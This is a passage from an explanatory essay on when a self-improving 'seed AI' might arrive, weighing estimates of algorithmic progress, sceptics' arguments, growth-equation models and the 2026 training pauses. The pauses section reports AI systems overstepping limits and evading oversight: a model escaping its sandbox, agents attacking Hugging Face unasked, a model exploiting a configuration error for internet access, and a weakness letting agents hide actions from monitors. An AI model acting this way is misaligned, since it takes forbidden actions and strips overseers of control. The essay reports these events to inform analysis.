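Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the method can compare two models with no benchmark in common. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year.

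To estimate algorithmic progress from this, the researchers had to separate the gains due to better methods from those due to more computation. They estimated the effect of computation from just 12 models in the Llama family, and their result depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a new model scores 0.5 units higher than an old one that used the same computation. If ten times more computation would also have added 0.5 units, the better method is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in computation, but if it would have added only 0.25, the method is equivalent to a 100-fold increase.

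The highest well-known estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of 57.

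| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (90% interval about 1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, secondary method | Combined benchmarks | median about 10 times (range 2 to 400) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 times; author's overall view 20 (80% interval 2 to 200) |

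MIRI's result rests on very uneven data, with a fall of about 2-fold a year at one level of performance and about 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion of the full analysis, a critic pointed out that newer models often use more computation to answer a question, which the estimate doesn't count. Developers may also have tuned the newer models to the benchmarks.

The figures 3 and 60 differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly someone can match an existing model with fewer resources. A follower can train on the leading model's answers (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is reachable. A seed AI would have no better model to copy, so its progress may be much slower.

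Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found that the error bars on published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he suggests this guess could easily change.

### Steady refinement and new methods

Even a precise rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't show how often someone invents a new method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations from those years in small experiments and found that, together, the innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10 times.

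Most of the rest came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the Transformer, and from finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. In one comparison, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Developers who only scaled up their Transformers would therefore seem to make algorithmic progress every year without inventing anything. The experiments were far smaller than real training runs, though, so the researchers had to extrapolate a long way.

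Byrnes uses this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) to argue that refinements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He tests his account on nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this drop combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account could fit, and he has never trained a language model.

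Better data and more efficient use of chips could help a language model become a borderline seed AI, but they don't show that a replacement for language models is getting closer. Anyone who projects a factor of 3 a year to 2039 is implicitly assuming that the gains from rare events like the invention of the Transformer will keep coming.

### Waiting for an unknown number of insights

A simple model shows how much the date depends on what is missing. Suppose that useful insights arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that a new method needs *k* of them. If *m* is the number expected in the time available, the chance of getting at least *k* is:

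P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With one insight every eight years on average, *m* is 13/8, or 1.625, for the thirteen years to the end of 2039.

| Insights needed | One every eight years | One every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 2 | 48% | 84% |
| 4 | 8% | 41% |

These rates are illustrative. Two people who agree on the pace of research can still differ by a factor of ten on the chance of AI by the late 2030s if one thinks it is one idea away and the other thinks it is four. If the brain depends on 20 innovations and researchers have found few of them, the chance is close to zero at either rate.

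Nobody can measure how many insights are missing without knowing what the finished method looks like. The rate of major discoveries is no easier to estimate, because people decide which past discoveries count as major only after seeing where they led. A list that includes only the Transformer gives a much slower rate than one that includes every change that made it practical. Some of the missing ideas may already be in papers that few people have read, in which case the wait is shorter than the model's estimate.

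The rate may also change. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a training run using roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and may cost $30,000 in five years. Many more people will then be able to try new methods. Even so, this reader gives only about a 20% chance of human-level AI within a decade if progress with language models stalls.

Language models could speed up the search as well. Byrnes expects them to help about as much as earlier research tools such as Google, while the leading AI companies expect them to do much of the research themselves. If the companies are right, language models might find the method that replaces them. A method that works would still need engineering and testing before it could improve an AI, and the model doesn't include that time.

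## The case that it will come later or not at all

People who doubt that a seed AI will arrive by the late 2030s have different objections. A few think no machine could keep improving itself, and others think one could, but much later. Many of the best-known sceptics object only to a rapid takeoff, in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or months. These sceptics can still expect a borderline seed AI by 2039, because such a system doesn't have to improve quickly.

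### Progress by a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a rapid takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson notes that people use tools to make better tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together, because A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. He says these bursts usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

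Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its own tools and keeps the main results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thinks anyone who expects a single AI to improve itself rapidly and take over the world should have to answer the same question.

The closest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much, since most tools also need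 thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

This makes it hard for one company to get far ahead of its rivals. Suppose a field produces 100 equally useful insights a year, and one company finds ten of them and keeps them secret. It has 100 insights to work with and its rivals have 90. To have twice as many as its rivals, it would need to find half of all the insights itself.

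Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this, along with the way early wins make later ones easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

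Both have some support from recent events. AI models now write much of the code that goes into their successors, a tighter feedback loop than Engelbart had. But the leading companies remain close together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described his company's lead in early 2026 as "several-month", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. The studies of catch-up progress also suggest that followers can match an older model with far less computation, so insights spread much as Hanson would expect.

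Hanson's argument is against a rapid takeoff by one small group, and it doesn't rule out a borderline seed AI. In a swap test, both improvers have the same chips, software libraries and published research, so the test could detect an improver gain even if most of the field's progress came from elsewhere.

### The bootstrap fallacy

In *Self-improving AI*, J. Storrs Hall (2007) examined the stronger claim that no machine could improve itself without limit. Some AI researchers call the belief in such a machine the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of attempts had all stalled. The most famous attempts, AM and Eurisko, were programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that came closer than others to open-ended learning before they stopped making progress.

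Hall gives two further arguments for the sceptics. First, chimpanzees can learn but will never build a chimp-level AI, however long they try, and humans might have a similar limit. Second, anything that learns quickly must make strong assumptions about what it will find, so it makes mistakes on problems where those assumptions don't hold. A learner with weak assumptions avoids this but is too slow to be useful.

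Hall still concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, because the scientific community already does it. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others start from different ones, and eventually someone's assumptions fit the problem. Hall argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community. His second example is evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds. By the sceptics' reasoning, it should have stalled at single-celled life.

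He denies that there will be a rapid takeoff. He thinks AIs could improve themselves without limit only if there were a community of them at the level of research scientists. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction looks wrong now that AI writes most of the code at Anthropic.

The need for a community may also be easier to meet than Hall thought, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model. But copies of one model share its assumptions and may all get stuck on the same problems, so they could do a great deal of work and still be a poor substitute for scientists who disagree with each other.

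### How much room software has left

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, bases his doubts on engineering. When a field is young, engineers can often improve one thing without making anything else worse. As it matures, they approach what he calls the Pareto frontier, where improving one thing makes another worse. Programmers reach this point quickly with each new games console, and even a very clever programmer is unlikely to make a 1970s Atari run a modern game engine.

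Cannell writes the limit on a system's intelligence roughly as follows:

intelligence = min(s × h × E, s × c × M)

Here *s* is the intelligence that the software gets from each unit of computation. The hardware provides *h* units of computation per joule and *c* per dollar, and the system has *E* joules and *M* dollars available. The smaller of *hE* and *cM* limits how much computation it can do. An AI can't build chip factories or power stations in a few days, so a takeoff that fast would need an enormous increase in *s*.

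He thinks such an increase is unlikely, because over hundreds of millions of years evolution repeatedly produced similar forms of intelligence, and AI researchers have since arrived at the same solutions. A design thousands of times more efficient would have to be one that neither evolution nor AI research has produced.

Training takes time as well. In 2023 Cannell estimated that all the high-end AI chips in the world, fewer than a million, could together perform about 10^26 operations a day. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that each further level would take ten times more. The first step beyond human level would therefore occupy every chip for somewhere between a few hours and ten days.

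Cannell gets the range from how much computation a human brain does in about 32 years. Byrnes also starts from the brain, but guesses that human-level AI needs only a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. On Cannell's figures for GPT-4, that would be about 10^22 operations, or 100 to 10,000 times less than his own estimate. So we evidently can't work out from the brain how efficient AI software can become.

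Some readers objected that Cannell's argument would also have ruled out humans pulling far ahead of other animals, and asked why an AI couldn't pull ahead of humans in the same way. Cannell replies in the essay that human brains are ordinary primate brains, scaled up and trained for longer. He attributes the leap to language, which let people pass on what they had learned, and he thinks that can happen only once. Another reader suggested that AIs could still gain a lot by working together, since they can share information much faster than people can.

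A better test is how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of AI performance has fallen. If it has fallen by a factor of 3 a year since Cannell wrote, the total reduction by December 2026 is about 50-fold. At Epoch's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, it is about 4,000-fold. Either reduction is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI software was already close to its limit in 2023.

These gains don't contradict Cannell's claim, because he was arguing against a sudden jump and they came over several years. He also allowed for software gains of perhaps a few factors of ten, though he thought developers would need most of them just to reach powerful AI. Part of the measured fall also comes from distillation, which only makes existing abilities cheaper.

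Rapid progress also uses up the remaining room for software improvement sooner. One reader of the essay expected software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before it had to wait for better hardware. If a factor of 1,000 remains today, it would run out in a little over six years at 3 times a year, and in three years at 10 times a year. Either way, that is well before the late 2030s. This limit might stop a full seed AI, unless better chips raised it. But a 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings, which would leave plenty of room for a borderline seed AI, since the same reader expected each generation to be less than twice as good as the one before.

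Cannell calls a fast takeoff "possible but unlikely", but he doesn't dispute the date either. He wrote in the same essay that human-level AI was close.

### Chips, power and experiments

Physical limits could push the date back even if the software can still improve a lot. They matter most if AI has to manage without people altogether. Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* when there will be "self-sufficient AI", which could run its own mines, power plants, chip factories and robots if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

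Lee's best example is the chip industry. He thinks that if all its workers disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what the workers know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on these tasks, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

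Getting enough robots is another obstacle. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid robot that can do what people do to the hundred million or more that an economy would need. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early success suggested.

A seed AI doesn't need this independence, because people can keep making its chips and generating its power. Lee's dates are therefore weak evidence about when one will exist. The part of the argument about supply still applies, because a shortage of chips or electricity would limit how many experiments an AI researcher could run. Cotra says that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two.

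Each new design also needs testing. Cannell points out that an AI that redesigns its own learning method has to train again. One reader replied that most rounds of redesign would involve only short additional training on existing models, so they could go much faster.

Even if chips, power and training together stretched each round to 18 months, a developer could still complete eight rounds between December 2026 and the end of 2039. Physical limits of this kind would delay a seed AI, but they would prevent one only if some necessary step never happened.

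### The pauses of 2026

Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Axios reported a two-week pause.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. He uses "pacing the frontier" to mean slowing progress without halting training. He gave two reasons for doing so. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or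 two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Coordinating a slowdown is harder than agreeing to one in principle, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

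Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters also reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days by Radar Digital's count (*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

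Anthropic then announced its own delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full stop or pause was "both infeasible and undesirable" but that companies should slow down. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

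| Company | What it held back in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, from August | two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, from September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | no new date reported |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, planned for November | at least six weeks |

These interruptions are short compared with the ten to thirteen years that remain. Holding back a release needn't slow research, because the company can still use the model internally. Outsiders can't easily check the other interruptions. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company released new models on 9 November.

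### How far a speed limit would move the date

Amodei also wants a law aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. It would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). People would use the time to study the new model, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own frontier models, with an exception for safety and security research.

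The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months, or less if developers used the time for other necessary work.

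A brief pause that delays a seed AI by 12 to 18 months can change whether one exists by the late 2030s only if it would otherwise arrive near the end of that period. The delay would move a 2030 arrival to 2031 or 2032, but it would push a system due in mid-2039 into the 2040s.

Competition between companies could also offset some of the delay. Amodei admits that Anthropic also speeds up the field when it stays ahead to set an example on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence too.

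A permanent limit on AI capability would be a barrier to a seed AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The company would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

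Amodei's proposal is stronger because regulators could block the training of a model that failed to meet safety standards. Refusing every application would stop a seed AI in their own country, but developers elsewhere could continue. Neither company has asked for such a ban. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, so a borderline seed AI that still relied on people could remain legal.

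## Whether gains from self-improvement compound

Gains compound if a better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue for any intelligence explosion as how much ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. Economists have a standard equation for such questions, and people who expect a seed AI soon, late or never are in effect disagreeing about which numbers to put in it.

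### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of an AI developer's software, defined so that doubling *A* halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

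growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when research increases. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate, but λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do about twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The growth rate rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

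Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 1.4 instead, each takes about 32% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.4 (r = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 years |
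| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 47 years |

Software can still become much more efficient even if progress slows. With β at 1.4, its efficiency doubles almost six times in the thirteen years from December 2026 to the end of 2039, a roughly 60-fold increase.

Gains can compound even if ideas are getting harder to find. When AI does all the research, they compound as long as β is smaller than λ. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which means β is above zero, as it is in industries from farming to semiconductors.

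Duplicated work can also change whether gains compound. *Lossy self-improvement*, a sceptical essay, argues that as a developer adds agents and computation, more of the work is duplicated or lost to friction. If this lowers λ from 1 to 0.6 while β stays at 0.8, *r* falls from 1.25 to 0.75, and growth slows down instead of speeding up.

### Limits on accelerating growth

With β at 0.8, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to no more than 7.7 years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely efficient in that time, which is impossible.

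Part of the problem, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time it takes one AI to produce the next rapidly approaches zero. In practice, each generation takes time to train and test. Suppose each generation takes at least three months and delivers one doubling. In the β = 0.8 case, the eleventh doubling and every one after it would take three months. Growth would be very fast but no longer accelerating.

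Software improvements also have limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit, in which AI is good at improving only one part of the process. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each take half the computation. If AI cuts the computation for one step to zero but can't improve the other, the total only halves. Progress may look exactly like compounding while the easy step still has room to improve, but then it stalls.

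### When people still do part of the work

So far the AI has done all the research. Now suppose that it does a fraction *f* and people do the rest. If the AI is *s* times as fast as people at its share, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does a fraction *f* of the research work and is *s* times as fast as people at that share, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 1/(1−*f*), however large *s* becomes. If AI does 80% of the work, the limit is 5. Research goes 3.6 times as fast when the AI is 10 times as fast as people at its share, and 4.8 times as fast when it is 100 times as fast. A swap test between those two AIs would show a clear improver gain, but another tenfold increase in the AI's speed would make research less than 4% faster.

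The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they can do more of whatever AI has sped up. Kwa considers what it would take for researchers to produce eight times as much code, as Anthropic's did. Suppose coding used to take up half of their time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double their code output, because the other work would take up all of their time. So either much of the new code is waste or the proportions are somewhat flexible. Kwa calculates that if this flexibility is limited, coding itself must have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers must have moved their time to other bottlenecks.

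### Scarce computing power

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If automation gave a developer a thousand times as many researchers overnight, the developer would still have the same chips.

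How much this matters depends on whether researchers can substitute thought for computation, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour *N* and experimental computation *E* matter equally at the start, a common formula for research input is

R = (½N^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

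When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(N × E). The table shows how R changes if labour grows and the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2 times |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

At σ = 0.5, extra labour can at most double research, the same limit as when AI does half the work, while at σ = 2 there is no limit. The three rows differ little for a modest increase in labour but greatly for a large one, so a laboratory could accurately measure the effect of its current agents and still not know what a thousand times as many would do.

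In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation. Both helped write the Cunningham paper, which describes their results as inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer useful experiments every year.

OpenAI later surveyed its researchers on what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of the team's computation or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. It would make no sense to give up 30% of the team's chips for more labour if chips were a strict bottleneck, so chips and labour seem to be substitutes to some extent. But the question was about a modest change, and the choice of σ matters least for those.

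The same answers imply a fairly small gain from AI. If 60% of a team can produce as much with agents as the whole team can without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Training computation could be another bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress in algorithms helps mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a better algorithm raises an AI's capabilities only if the developer also has enough computation to use it. Capabilities would then stop improving once the supply of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. More hopefully, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. An AI limited to a fixed number of chips might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

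Over thirteen years, though, the number of chips won't stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next AI better. This loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop alone would fade. It is much slower because it requires new factories and power stations, and so far investors, rather than AI revenue, have paid for most of the growth.

### First estimates

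The returns to research, *r*, can be estimated from past growth rates. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in research must have just offset the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency (*A*) divided by the growth rate of research input (*R*). Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, which makes *r* equal to 1, exactly on the borderline.

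That number could easily be wrong. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, as in Epoch's best guess, and research input still tripled, *r* would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Epoch's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives values from 0.6 to 3.6. Research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than before, and software progress hasn't sped up to match, *r* is lower than the historical figures suggest.

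The equation above also assumed that doubling *A* doubles the amount of research, which is only true once AI does all of it. At present people do much of the work, so a better AI adds less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the strength of the loop into three factors:

strength = r × (gain in research per point of capability) × (points gained from better software)

Acceleration sustains itself if the strength is above 1. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which builds on the common scale by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Past models gained about 6.5 points each time the computation behind them grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and the researchers assume that better software has the same effect as more computation. With *r* at 1, each point would have to raise research output by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for acceleration to sustain itself.

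To see how close AI has come, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of models from 3.7 Sonnet's generation found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, or a loop strength of 0.56. This estimate is rough, partly because the 16-point gain is for Opus 4.8 while the survey was about Mythos Preview. It probably also overstates AI's effect on research, since labour is only one input.

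Both the true productivity gain and *r* matter a great deal. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies the same calculation to those figures and to the fourfold gain.

| Gain in research output over 16 points | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
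| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

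Agents that work alone provide some evidence against compounding. Some of the same researchers tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agent found its first improvements far more cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This fits the idea that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then struggle, but it comes from a single run, and another agent might get further.

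### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker than the fourfold figure implies. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He links the estimate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own numbers put the figure at only 1.8. With their other numbers unchanged, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research output by 1.3 to 1.6 instead of four. That is low, but not far from what OpenAI's researchers implied when they said how many colleagues they would trade for their agents.

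Naam's best evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real research. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. In OpenAI's records of its own research tasks from the first seven months of 2026, agents reached 80% success without help only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. If he is right, benchmark gains speed up research less than they seem to, and the self-improvement loop is weaker.

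Whether gains compound depends on how fast real research ability grows and how much of that growth comes from AI, so a short time horizon doesn't rule out compounding. Naam found that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. But in OpenAI's later figures, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Naam replied in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80% success had still grown far more slowly than forecasters predicted. Both can be true, since a model can get much better at long tasks before it becomes reliable even at short ones.

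He also argued in September that there was no sign of progress speeding up. Within six weeks, METR reported one.

### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

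The effect on software may be larger than the overall 1.9-fold increase. If better software and more computation had contributed equally to the old pace, and computation's contribution stayed the same, software would have to contribute 2.8 times as much as before to raise the total 1.9-fold.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about it several times.

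Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of three unreleased models rule this out.

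Even if every number is right, a doubling of the pace doesn't show that gains compound. AI that did half the research instantly would also double the pace, but only once. The finding about training computation also doesn't cover the chips that run experiments and agents. Critics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, point out that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. If much of the extra research comes from that spending, *R* is rising because of the budget, and progress would slow when the budget stopped growing.

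Anthropic's staff also said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). If productivity rises 15% per ECI point, it doubles in about five points, so the staff's answers would put the loop above the threshold if the two models are less than five points apart. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

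### Where a borderline seed AI falls

In this model, a borderline seed AI has a loop whose strength is between 0 and 1, or a stronger loop that still needs people at some steps. Such an AI could exist even if Naam is right that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak for an explosion.

A strength above zero isn't quite enough, though. Most of the estimates above describe people working faster with AI tools, but a borderline seed AI's own changes have to make it better at improving itself.

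A swap test measures how much better the improver has become. The equation also includes how much harder the remaining problems are, which the test can't measure. The earlier and later improvers start from the same system, so *A* is the same for both and the effect of β cancels out. To measure the difficulty, an experimenter can reverse the test and have one improver work on both the earlier and the later system.

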